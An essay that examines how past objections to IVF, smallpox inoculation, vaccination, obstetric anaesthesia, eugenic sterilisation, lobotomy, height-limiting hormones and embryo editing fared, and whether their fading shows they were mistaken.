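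In Britain, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock tried to settle the rules for IVF and embryo research in 1984. Its members disagreed about how much protection an embryo deserves, so the majority looked for rules that people with different beliefs could accept. IVF would continue under a licensing authority. Researchers could study embryos, but could not keep them alive in the laboratory beyond fourteen days after fertilisation. Several members dissented from the recommendations on research, but Parliament adopted the main proposals in 1990. The compromise reassured people who feared that scientists would recognise no limits. It offered much less to those who think an embryo is already a person, because they consider destroying it equally wrong before and after fourteen days.

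American opinion has divided in the same way. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reported far less opposition to IVF in May 2024 than in 1978. But the public is about as divided on discarding embryos as it was two weeks after Louise Brown's birth that year.

| Subject | 1978 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IVF | 60% in favour, 27% opposed | 82% morally acceptable, 10% morally wrong |
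| IVF, among churchgoers | 51% in favour, 35% opposed | 63% morally acceptable, 25% morally wrong |
| Discarding spare embryos | 45% would allow it, 40% would not (women only) | 49% moral, 43% not |

These comparisons are rough because the wording changed. The Conversation similarly compares the 28% who opposed IVF in 1978 with the 12% who called it morally wrong in 2013, but a person can oppose something without thinking it immoral. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* is better evidence of a trend because the same researchers polled Australians over twenty years. Support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Opposition did fade, but it was a minority view throughout those years and could not have fallen very far.

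Other recent surveys give similar results. Pew Research Center's *Americans overwhelmingly say access to IVF is a good thing* (April 2024) reports that 70% called access a good thing and 8% called it a bad thing. Verasight's *Americans broadly support IVF access* (2024) reports that 74% supported infertile patients' right to IVF, including 21% who wanted restrictions (the pollster's example was a ban on discarding unused embryos).

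The disagreement over embryos became a legal one in February 2024, when Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under state law. Baptist News Global reports that the legislature then passed a law protecting IVF patients and providers from liability. In June, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution criticising the "continued freezing, stockpiling, and ultimate destruction" of embryos. PBS's *More than 6 in 10 Americans support protecting access* notes that a bill to protect IVF nationally failed in the Senate the same month.

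The public has not settled its views on these issues. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that 62% wanted to protect access to IVF, while a quarter wanted to make it illegal to destroy embryos created in the process and four in ten had no opinion either way. Verasight's *Americans are unsure how embryo laws would affect IVF access* (2025) found that 27% expected laws that treat IVF embryos as children to make IVF harder for people trying to have a family, 25% expected them to make it easier, and the rest expected no effect or were unsure. Many people who approve of IVF have probably never had to decide what they think about the embryos.

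The Catholic Church also objects that IVF separates having children from the loving union of husband and wife, as Our Sunday Visitor's *Gallup poll* explains. This objection would apply even if no embryo ever died, so no improvement in technique can answer it. Most Catholics ignore the teaching, but some may not know it. Catholic News Agency's *Poll* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,000 Catholic voters in which support for IVF fell by 14 points, to below half, after the questioner explained the Church's reasons. EWTN News, a Catholic broadcaster, commissioned the survey, and people often move towards an argument they have just heard and then move back. Still, the fall suggests that opposition had faded without the objection being answered.

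Many people who are used to IVF still worry about newer reproductive technologies. The Federalist's *4 In 5 Americans Are 'Concerned' About Silicon Valley's Unregulated Embryo-Screening Scheme* (2025) covers a poll by the Ethics and Public Policy Center in which four in five Americans aged 18 to 45 were concerned about unregulated embryo screening. Hardly anyone in that age group can remember a time before IVF. The center favours restrictions, and the word "unregulated" probably raised the figure.

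### Smallpox in Boston

Inoculation is much older than vaccination. A healthy person received matter from a smallpox sore through a cut in the skin, usually had a mild case, and was then immune. People in parts of Africa and Asia had done this for generations. In 1721, during a smallpox epidemic in Boston, the minister Cotton Mather urged the town's doctors to try it. Mather had learned of it from Onesimus, an enslaved African man in his household. Only one doctor, Zabdiel Boylston, agreed.

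William Douglass, the only physician in town with a medical degree, led the opposition, which was widespread and sometimes violent. Town officials told Boylston to stop, and someone threw a lit grenade through Mather's window. Opponents said that a doctor must not make a healthy person ill, that inoculated people would spread the disease, and that human beings should leave such matters to God. Several of Boston's leading ministers supported inoculation and most of its doctors did not, so the dispute was not a contest between science and religion.

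By Boylston's count, six of the roughly 240 people he inoculated died, or about 2.5%, compared with 844 of the nearly 5,900 others who caught smallpox in the ordinary way, or about 14%. Nobody had assigned people to the two groups at random, and Boylston's patients may have been healthier to begin with, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Even with these death rates, refusing inoculation could be reasonable, because a person who declined might never catch smallpox. Inoculation was the safer choice only for someone whose chance of catching the disease was above about 17%, since 17% of 14.3% is roughly 2.5%. The case for it was strong in Boston, where about half the town caught smallpox that year, and weaker in a remote village with no smallpox nearby. Douglass was also right that Boylston's patients could infect their neighbours, who had never agreed to the risk and could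 die from it.

Opposition in Boston declined over the next few decades, first as evidence accumulated and then as technique changed, with towns beginning to isolate inoculated people in special hospitals. Familiarity with the practice followed. Even Douglass came to accept it. When smallpox returned in 1764, nearly 5,000 Bostonians had themselves inoculated and only about 700 caught the disease naturally.

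### Vaccination, and a reversal

In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, protected people against smallpox. Vaccination, as this use of cowpox was called, removed the most serious objection to inoculation because a vaccinated person could not give anyone smallpox. Resistance then grew because vaccination became compulsory. Parliament required it for infants in England and Wales in 1853, and from 1867 officials could fine the same parents repeatedly. In 1885 tens of thousands of people marched against the law in Leicester.

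Some marchers disliked putting matter from an animal into a child, and some doubted that vaccination worked at all. Others pointed out that doctors often vaccinated one child with material from another's arm, which sometimes passed on syphilis. Many objected mainly to compulsion. In 1898 Parliament let parents with a conscientious objection apply for an exemption, and doctors switched to material grown on calves, which could not carry syphilis. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court held in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) that compulsory vaccination laws were reasonable measures to protect public health. Lawyers advising the Ethics Advisory Board cited that decision when they considered whether a state could regulate IVF.

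By the middle of the twentieth century, most people in rich countries accepted vaccines, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated. A historian writing around then could reasonably have said that opposition to vaccines had faded.

Opposition has since returned, chiefly to other vaccines. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 40% of Americans said it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children, down from 64% in 2001. In the 2024–25 school year, a record 3.6% of American kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine. In 2025 the United States had more than 2,000 cases of measles, the most in over thirty years, and three people died. That September, Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all of the state's vaccine requirements, and in January 2026 federal health officials cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases they recommended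 vaccinating every child against.

No discovery about the measles vaccine explains this, since it is still safe and very effective, and large studies have refuted the claim that it causes autism. The objection to compulsion is different. Parliament and the Supreme Court had only decided how far the law should accommodate it, without showing that it was mistaken, so a later generation could take it up again. The last few years have shown that anyone who told an objector in 1980 that history had settled the question would have been wrong.

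### Pain relief in childbirth

In 1847 the Scottish doctor James Young Simpson began giving women ether, and then chloroform, during labour. According to the familiar story, clergymen were outraged because God had told Eve in Genesis that she would bear children in sorrow, and they gave way after Queen Victoria took chloroform in 1853. *Doctor James Young Simpson, Rabbi Abraham De Sola* (Cohen, 1996) refers to a "religious furor", and *Snow — at Christmas*, a light-hearted article in an Australian medical journal, describes Simpson confronting the Church's objections. The comparison may appeal to people who think that opponents of enhancement are clinging to pointless suffering.

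Farr (1980), in *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia*, examined the arguments people made at the time and concluded that the religious opposition was a myth that historians had created. Opponents mainly wanted to preserve the sensation of pain, either because they thought patients needed it to survive or because it helped doctors judge how a labour was going. Some also made moral arguments. The dispute lasted less than fifteen years.

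The myth probably comes largely from Simpson, who published a pamphlet answering religious objections in December 1847. Later writers could easily assume from its length that he had faced many objectors. Some evidence does suggest that people had religious concerns. Doctors at Edinburgh's maternity hospital gave anaesthesia noticeably more often in the months after the pamphlet than in the months before, perhaps because it reassured people. But chloroform, which was easier to use than ether, had arrived only about six weeks before the pamphlet and could also explain the increase. In 1849 the editors of a Canadian medical journal asked Abraham De Sola, a rabbi, what the verse in Genesis meant, and he replied that the Hebrew referred to toil and not to pain. So some readers were evidently troubled, but this evidence falls far short of showing that the churches campaigned against anaesthesia.

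The doctors' objections to chloroform deserve more respect than they get in the story. According to *John Snow's Practice of Obstetric Anesthesia*, Simpson blamed criticism from London on jealousy and prejudice, but his first paper described only six patients and he had little evidence for his claim that chloroform made childbirth safer. In January 1848, fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener died under chloroform while a doctor was removing her toenail. John Snow, a London doctor, then did much of the work that Simpson had not done. He studied how much of each drug a patient could safely breathe and built equipment to control the dose.

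Obstetric anaesthesia is therefore a poor example of moral opposition that faded through familiarity. The dispute was mostly medical, and doctors resolved it fairly quickly by learning more and using the drugs better. An AI advisor would be repeating a legend if it told a religious user that the clergy fought against chloroform, to suggest that today's objections will look equally silly.

Some people also still believe that labour pain has some value. Many women prefer to give birth without drugs, and some of them say the experience matters to them. But hardly anyone now thinks this is a reason to withhold pain relief from a woman who wants it.

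### How each objection ended

Evidence refuted the prediction that IVF would produce large numbers of abnormal children. It also refuted the claims that inoculation was more dangerous than facing an epidemic without it, and that women needed the pain of labour to survive childbirth.

Other objections lost their force because people changed the practice. Transferring single embryos prevented most multiple births, and careful dosing made chloroform less dangerous. Isolation hospitals and then cowpox stopped patients from spreading smallpox, and material from calves ended the risk of syphilis. These objections were largely right, and patients were better off because people acted on them. Exemptions and the fourteen-day rule were different concessions, which made a dispute easier to live with but did not settle it.

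The belief that IVF is wrong because it is unnatural lost adherents without being disproved. In 1978, most American women seem to have believed that only married couples should have IVF. That belief also lost adherents, though later research on children raised by gay and single parents gave people some reason to drop it. No experiment has shown that the Catholic teaching on IVF is false, and it is hard to see how one could.

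The objection to destroying embryos has lost few adherents. It is also the objection to IVF that applies most directly to embryo screening, since parents who choose one embryo for its genes usually leave others unused.

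## Opposition that proved right, and one case still open

The fact that hardly anyone now defends forced sterilisation doesn't prove its early opponents right, just as the popularity of IVF doesn't prove its critics wrong. In 1937 most Americans supported sterilising some people against their will. If public opinion decided who was right, the opponents would have been wrong that year and right a few decades later, even though their arguments hadn't changed.

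### What counts as vindication

An objection counts as vindicated if the harm it predicted occurred, or if there are good reasons to accept its principle besides the fact that people later did.

Whether a harm vindicates the person who predicted it depends partly on how it came about. Kass warned that IVF would injure children, and it did injure many. But his warning was about birth defects, and the injuries came from triplets being born prematurely, so they don't vindicate it.

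Principles are harder to judge, because everyone thinks their own are well supported. One check is whether people who defended the practice accepted the objector's principle in other cases. If they did, the objector had found an inconsistency in their views, and we can judge the objection without appealing to modern attitudes.

Some objections to policies we now condemn were still bad objections. Walter Fernald, who ran an institution in Massachusetts, opposed sterilisation laws by warning that sterilised people would encourage vice and spread venereal disease. Our disgust at those laws today doesn't make his warning foresight. The cases that follow are famous because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often objectors are right.

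### Sterilising people to improve the population

Eugenics was a movement to improve the inherited qualities of a population by influencing who had children. It is the closest historical precedent for human enhancement because its supporters wanted to make later generations cleverer, healthier and better behaved, rather than to heal anyone.

Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. The laws mostly covered people in state institutions whom officials had labelled insane, epileptic or "feeble-minded". "Feeble-minded" was supposed to mean low intelligence, but officials also used it for poor women who had children outside marriage.

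Virginia's 1924 sterilization law closely followed a model that Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office had designed to survive a court challenge. Officials chose Carrie Buck for the test case. Her foster parents had sent her to a state institution at 17, after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. Her mother already lived at the institution. A social worker testified that Buck's baby, then a few months old, did not look quite normal. Laughlin gave written evidence about the family's heredity without having met them. Buck's lawyer had once sat on the institution's board, and he called no witnesses.

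The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. The comparison was poor, because in the vaccination case, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a man who refused had to pay a five-dollar fine, and an unvaccinated person could infect a neighbour within days. Virginia proposed to operate on Buck by force because of what her descendants might be like. Buck's daughter later made her school's honour roll, and died of an illness at eight.

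American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, about a third of them in California, and some states continued into the 1970s. Germany, whose Nazi law of 1933 resembled Laughlin's model, sterilised about 400,000.

*Fortune* magazine's 1937 poll found that about two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising "mental defectives", 63% favoured sterilising criminals, and only 15% opposed both. An advisor that judged objections by the number of objectors would have given these very little weight.

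### The opponents of sterilisation

The most prominent opponent was the Catholic Church. In the encyclical *Casti Connubii* (1930), Pope Pius XI wrote that public officials have no direct power over the bodies of their subjects, and may not damage the body of someone who has committed no crime, for eugenic reasons or any other. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent in *Buck v. Bell*, was Catholic, though he gave no reasons for his dissent. Louisiana, with its large Catholic population, never passed a sterilisation law.

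The English writer G. K. Chesterton attacked eugenics in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922). He objected mainly to a British law that let the authorities confine people classed as "feeble-minded". He argued that the term was so loose that officials could apply it to almost any poor person they found troublesome, and that nobody knew enough about heredity to have such power.

Some scientists doubted the biology. Many eugenicists believed that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, which causes a condition only in people who inherit two copies. Reginald Punnett, a British geneticist who did not oppose eugenics, showed in 1917 why sterilisation would work very slowly if they were right. Suppose one person in 100 has the condition. About 18 others carry one copy of the gene without having the condition, so sterilising the affected person would stop only two of the 20 copies from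 being passed on.

If *q* is the harmful version's share of all copies of the gene, sterilising every affected person for *n* generations reduces that share to *q*/(1 + *nq*). The share of people with the condition is the square of the harmful version's share. If one person in 100 has the condition at the start, *q* is 0.1, and it takes about 22 generations, or more than five centuries, to reduce the rate to one in 1,000, and 90 generations to reduce it to one in 10,000.

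The statistician R. A. Fisher, who supported eugenics, replied in 1924 that feeble-mindedness would fall by about 17% in the first generation alone, which he thought well worth having. His arithmetic was right, but both men had assumed a gene for feeble-mindedness that did not exist. The label covered many conditions, some caused by illness or neglect, and was also applied to many people who were simply poor. In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association, chaired by the psychiatrist Abraham Myerson, found no sound scientific basis for compulsory sterilisation.

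### A correct forecast that opposition would fade

Some advocates treated the objections as prejudices that would pass. In 1905, Francis Galton, who founded the eugenics movement, considered the complaint that human nature would never tolerate interference with marriage. He answered that people in different societies had accepted monogamy, bans on marrying outside the tribe and bans on marrying within it, and had come to regard these rules as sacred. He expected that eugenic rules could gain the same authority.

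Galton was writing about marriage, but his forecast was quite accurate. By 1937, most Americans supported a surgical practice far more intrusive than anything he had discussed. Their support did not show that the objections were mistaken, because Galton had explained only how people might stop objecting.

Holmes reportedly wondered whether Butler would have the courage to vote with the majority despite his religion, as though faith were the only possible reason to dissent. The American Eugenics Society tried persuasion instead, holding sermon competitions that many Protestant ministers entered. Religious opinion was therefore divided, and an observer in 1930 could not have determined who was right by asking which side was religious.

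Chesterton's warning passes the test most clearly. Officials did use the vague label against people who were merely poor or inconvenient, including Carrie Buck. By the 1960s, most of the people North Carolina sterilised were Black. The scientific objections also pass, because later research on heredity confirmed that the programme rested on a mistake.

The Catholic principle has to pass in the other way. American law already contained something like it, since a New York court had held in 1914 that every adult "of sound mind" has a right to decide what happens to his own body. A defender of Virginia's law could reply that Buck was not of sound mind, and that the operation would help her because she could then leave the institution. But a guardian may decide for someone only in that person's interest. The state itself was confining her, and it wanted the operation mainly for the sake of the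 population, grounds on which it would hardly have let a surgeon take one of her kidneys.

This supports the objection to force, but not the other part of the Church's teaching, that sterilisation is wrong even for an adult who freely asks for it. So *Casti Connubii* doesn't show that the Church is probably right about IVF, because the objection to force doesn't apply to a treatment that adults freely choose.

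Defenders of enhancement point out that nobody is proposing to force it on people, and the objection to force doesn't apply to parents who choose for themselves. Chesterton's doubts about the eugenicists' knowledge of heredity apply better, since a company that sells parents a genetic forecast of intelligence may also know less than it claims.

### Lobotomy and the quiet patient

Lobotomy was a treatment for mental illness, so it bears on enhancement only by analogy. In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began having a surgeon destroy connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. Moniz reported that most of his first twenty patients had recovered or improved, though he had followed them only briefly. Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who had sent him many of these patients, thought the operation had diminished them and refused to send more.

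The American doctors Walter Freeman and James Watts took up lobotomy in 1936. The operation left one of their patients, Rosemary Kennedy, a sister of the future president, barely able to walk or speak at 23. Moniz received a Nobel Prize in 1949, and American surgeons performed about 5,000 lobotomies that year. The American total was at least 40,000.

The critics mainly complained that doctors were mistaking quiet patients for healthy ones. In 1949 Nolan Lewis, who directed New York's State Psychiatric Institute, asked whether quieting a patient was a cure, and said he was disturbed by the number of "zombies" these operations produced. The strongest support for the critics came from Freeman, a defender of the operations, who described the result as a surgically induced childhood and reported that patients often lost initiative and had to relearn how to behave. He thought relief from torment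 justified these effects.

For some patients it may have been. In a survey of more than 10,000 people who had the operation in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954, doctors judged that about 41% had recovered or greatly improved, while about 4% had died. But the survey had no comparison group, and some patients would have improved anyway. In 1958, the psychiatrist A. A. Robin compared patients who had undergone the operation with similar patients who had not, and found no clear advantage.

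Lobotomy's critics were right about the harm they described, which was permanent, but they contributed little to the operation's decline. That came mainly after 1954, when American hospitals began using the antipsychotic drug chlorpromazine. If the drug had arrived ten years later, surgeons would probably have gone on operating, even though the objections would have been just as sound.

The hospital staff who decided which patients had improved also found a calm ward easier to run. Someone considering a brain implant that promises calm or concentration should ask who will judge the result. An employer might consider the implant a success if the user worked longer hours and had stopped caring about anything else.

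### The girls whom doctors kept shorter

From the late 1950s, doctors in several rich countries gave high doses of oestrogen to healthy girls who seemed likely to become very tall. The hormone makes the growing ends of the bones close early. Parents worried that a six-foot daughter would have trouble finding a husband, or a job as a dancer or air hostess. Because the girls weren't ill, the treatment was enhancement by the usual definition, though it was meant to limit height, while other doctors were giving short boys growth hormone to increase it.

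In a 2004 study in *The Lancet*, Alison Venn and colleagues compared 371 Australian women who had taken the hormone treatment with 409 who had not. Doctors had assessed all of them for tallness when they were girls. The treated women were 1.8 times as likely to have tried for a year or more without becoming pregnant, and about twice as likely to have taken fertility drugs. Their chance of conceiving in each month of trying was about 40% lower. Dutch researchers later found that the problem was worse at higher doses, which makes it more likely that the hormone was the cause.

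The same Australian group asked the women what they thought of the decision. Of the untreated women, 99% were glad they had not been treated, while 42% of the treated women were dissatisfied. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much their height had bothered them, but the contrast is large, and it suggests that many of the tall girls would have come to like the height that worried their parents.

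At the time, some doctors questioned giving powerful hormones to healthy children for a social reason, but there was no organised opposition and hardly any public debate. In 1965 there were far more moral objections to IVF, even though it did not yet exist.

The lack of objections was little evidence that the treatment was safe, because there would have been about as few if it were dangerous. The harm appeared only when the girls tried to have children, ten or twenty years later, and by then a woman who had trouble conceiving had no particular reason to connect it with pills she took at thirteen.

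Suppose, as an invented example, that one in five new treatments of this kind does serious harm, and that nobody objects to the safe ones. If people object to nine in ten of the harmful ones, a treatment that draws no objections has about a 2% chance of being harmful, down from 20%. If they object to only one in ten, the chance is still about 18%. Oestrogen was closer to the second case, as any enhancement will be if its harms appear late, in people who have not yet thought to look for them. An advisor that finds no controversy about a new hormone or supplement should therefore check how long researchers have followed the people who took it.

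### He Jiankui and the ban he broke

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter a cell.

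The embryos He Jiankui edited were healthy. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the edit was more like a risky vaccine than a cure. Scientists objected that the children had gained almost nothing in return for unknown dangers, and that objection was sound however the twins turn out. Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* recounts that a Chinese court convicted He of illegal medical practice and that he served three years in prison. The Center's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* describes a later Chinese guideline that prohibits editing embryos for reproduction. The guideline also says that clinical research could be considered only after "broad social consensus", which no laboratory can achieve by improving its methods.

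In May 2025, three societies that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives their reasons: the technique was unsafe, there was no compelling medical need, and the world had neither the regulation nor the ethical agreement to proceed. The societies' members make their living from editing cells that patients don't pass on, so they were hardly hostile to genetic technology. That makes their technical judgment more credible, although they also have a commercial reason to keep scandal away from their field.

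### Two accounts of the same experiment

In June 2026 the safety objection seemed to have become much weaker. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported the use of a newer method, base editing, on human embryos in the laboratory. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and early embryos are bad at repairing such cuts. A base editor instead nicks one strand and changes a single letter.

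The team at Columbia University targeted one gene that affects cholesterol and two that affect haemoglobin. Of 77 cells from 13 embryos, 61% had the cholesterol edit in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one copy, and 16% had no edit. None of the 124 samples they checked at that site showed a large deletion, whereas CRISPR had produced deletions there.

Other problems remained. Seven of nine embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all carry the same edit. All 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA stopped developing within days, while about a third of those that received it as a protein developed further.

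In The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, the bioethicists Emily Packard Dawson and Lainie Friedman Ross complained that the team had released its results before outside experts could challenge them, and that news reports were making the method sound safer than it was. The final version appeared in *Nature* three months later. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, large deletions did occur, though much less often than with CRISPR, along with other unpredictable changes. Dieter Egli, who led the work, concluded that safe clinical use is not currently possible.

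Events vindicated this objection within a single summer. The June result was less reassuring than it looked. If 2% of samples had a large deletion, there would still be about an 8% chance of finding none in 124, and a higher chance if cells from the same embryo tend to be alike. The researchers did acknowledge in June that clinical use "remains premature", as Scientific American reported.

### Companies that want to go ahead

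Several startups have set out to make edited babies possible. One of them, Preventive, has raised $30 million. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2025). A reporter told KQED that the company's executives had privately spoken of a couple interested in taking part. Preventive's founder called this inaccurate and said there would be no pregnancy until enough preclinical research had been done.

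The Center for Genetics and Society notes that two others, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, closed within about a year of launching because of money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. It promises to work only in the United States, under independent ethical oversight, on severe inherited diseases.

American law now blocks trials with edited embryos. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes a clause in the 2027 spending bill that would stop the Food and Drug Administration from using its funds even to receive an application for such a trial. Congress has renewed a ban of this kind each year since 2015, and it would lapse without renewal.

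Few couples need editing to avoid passing on a disease, which is the purpose the companies cite. Most people who carry a harmful gene can produce some healthy embryos and choose among them. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 19 single-gene disorders, that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to couples whose embryos would all be affected. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common.

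At a 2025 meeting in California, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a slide that said "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement" and told the audience that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. Opponents and enthusiasts can thus agree that there is little medical need for germline modification but disagree about whether that is a reason to stop.

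### Which objections better technique would answer

The objections about deletions, stray edits and mosaic embryos concern current techniques. If researchers could edit an embryo reliably and prove before a pregnancy began that they had done so, it would be unreasonable to keep raising these objections.

That may take a long time. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, and in a mosaic embryo those few may be fine while others aren't. Stepan Jerabek, the lead author of the Columbia study, adds that an editor has to damage DNA to change it, so the risk may shrink but never disappear. It would then matter how the risk compared with that of ordinary conception, the standard Kass eventually accepted for IVF.

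Effects on later generations are a harder problem, because improving the tool can't reveal them in advance. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (November 2025) asked for safety data from several generations of monkeys. Macaques take about four years to mature, so two generations would take most of the ten-year moratorium, and monkeys can't show whether an edit affects something like human speech.

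According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging ways to reverse edits undermine the case for a complete ban on germline editing. Reversal would answer much of the worry about passing on a mistake for ever. Habermas feared that a child could never reply to her designers, and reversal would answer him only if she could undo the edit in her own body, not just avoid passing it on to her children.

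The claim that there is no medical need for embryo editing depends partly on how safe the technique is. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, told Undark that if editing proved safe, it might also help older women who produce only a few embryos, some of them affected by a genetic disease. The clinic would probably have to inject all of those embryos, including the healthy ones, because it has to edit them before it can test them. Injecting healthy embryos would be hard to defend now, but much easier if the injection were harmless.

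Several objections would still apply even if the technique were perfectly safe and effective. They include Sandel's complaint about mastery and the Catholic objection to destroying embryos, which also applies to the laboratory research. Worries about inequality would become more urgent, because rich families could then buy their children an advantage. ISCT itself says that ethical and governance concerns would remain after the safety studies. *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), a statement by the organisers of an international summit on genome editing, calls for public debate that no longer starts from the science.

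Opponents usually lead with safety. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives medical need, safety and unresolved ethics as three grounds for the same ten-year wait. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, since people who disagree about designing children can agree that it shouldn't be done unsafely. But if the public mostly hears about stray edits, a trial without any in 2036 may seem to have answered every objection, including those it did not address.

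The optimists can make a similar mistake. *Reason* grants that safety concerns may have merit for now but calls the other fears overblown, partly because intelligence and athletic ability depend on many genes working together. That complexity is a good reason not to expect designed geniuses soon, but how much of an obstacle it is also depends on present technique, and the Columbia team has already edited more than one gene in the same embryo.

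## Why objections fade and whether fading shows they were mistaken

If most people approve of embryo editing in 2060, many of them will look back on today's objections as prejudice. Their approval alone won't prove them right, because people give up objections for bad reasons as well as good ones.

### Evidence, habit and new generations

Some objections fade because people learn they were false. Anyone who opposed IVF for fear of deformed babies had a reason to reconsider when the first IVF baby was born healthy. When opinion changes for this reason, it tends to change soon after the news, and it should change most among people who had that worry.

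Habituation weakens an objection through familiarity, without any new evidence or argument. In a 2023 experiment, the psychologists Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Daniel Effron sent 607 Americans text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After fifteen days, participants judged the acts they had read about repeatedly to be less unethical than acts they were reading about for the first time. Reading about an act repeatedly doesn't make it any less wrong, so habituation can weaken a sound objection.

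Habituation can also be narrow. Paul Rozin found in 2008 that medical students became less disgusted by death and cut bodies after months of dissecting a cadaver, but other things disgusted them as much as before. This may partly explain why people who are comfortable with IVF can still worry about embryo screening.

Familiarity often brings evidence, though. A Prindle Institute article (2023) links the growth in support for same-sex marriage to the many people, including Dick Cheney and other Republican politicians, who discovered that a friend or relative was gay. A father who sees that his daughter and her wife are devoted to each other has learned something about same-sex couples. Similarly, people who know a happy, healthy child whose genes were edited will have some evidence about what editing does to children, but none about whether it is wrong to destroy embryos.

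An objection can also fade without anyone changing their mind, as the people who hold it die and younger people don't adopt it. This happens slowly. If 80% of the oldest adults and 40% of the youngest object to something, and new adults replace 2% of the adult population each year, opposition falls by 8 percentage points in a decade. The young may know more or may just have grown up with different habits, so the change doesn't show who is right. Generational replacement can also strengthen an objection. In Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025), most Americans aged 55 and over accepted medical testing on animals, but most of those under 35 did not.

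### Making peace with what has happened

People may also talk themselves into accepting what they can't change. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested this in three field studies by comparing people's views just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it had begun. After a smoking ban took effect in Ontario, smokers remembered doing a smaller share of their past smoking in the places it covered. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably just after his inauguration than just before it.

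A few days is too short to find out whether a ban works, so experience can hardly explain these shifts. Laurin's explanation is that when an expected event happens, we "find ways of twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better about it" (Association for Psychological Science, *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*).

Objections to a change may fade even before it happens. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons*, argue that people find an outcome more desirable when they think it is more likely. Before the 2000 US election, both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable the likelier he seemed to win. Telling people that human enhancement is inevitable could therefore weaken their objections without answering any of them.

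These effects have limits. Laurin's studies covered only days, so they can't show whether the warmer feelings last. Most people also care less about water bottles than about the design of children. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but that attitudes changed less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

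The same article predicts that New York motorists will come to view a charge for driving into the city more favorably, however it affects their commute. If approval would rise whether or not the charge worked, the rise is no evidence that it works. Likewise, any approval that embryo editing gained simply by becoming legal would be no evidence in its favor. But this reasoning also counts against some of the present opposition. Editing embryos to make babies is now illegal in many countries, and people may have found reasons to like the ban because it is the law.

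In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Cushman defends inventing reasons after the fact. People often act sensibly from instinct or custom without knowing why, and looking for a reason afterwards can help them discover what made the action sensible. This defence is plausible when people are explaining their own behaviour, but weaker when they are finding reasons to like a decision that a legislature or a company made for them.

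### Arguments that spread

These causes don't explain why some objections fade much faster than others. In *Trends in public opinion*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues point out that American opinion on gay rights changed dramatically while opinion on abortion hardly changed. They think the difference comes from the kinds of argument available to each side.

Their theory is that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness, and in later versions liberty, but that arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. Imagine 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, each group evenly divided over a practice that harm and fairness arguments favour. Everyone hears one argument from a random person, so about 250 liberal opponents hear an argument for the practice and about 250 liberal supporters hear one against it. If 10% of those opponents change their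 minds but only 6% of those supporters do, 25 liberals switch to supporting the practice and 15 switch to opposing it. Conservatives respond to both kinds of argument, so 25 switch each way. Supporters are now slightly in the majority, so people hear more arguments for the practice than against it, and conservatives begin to shift towards supporting it too.

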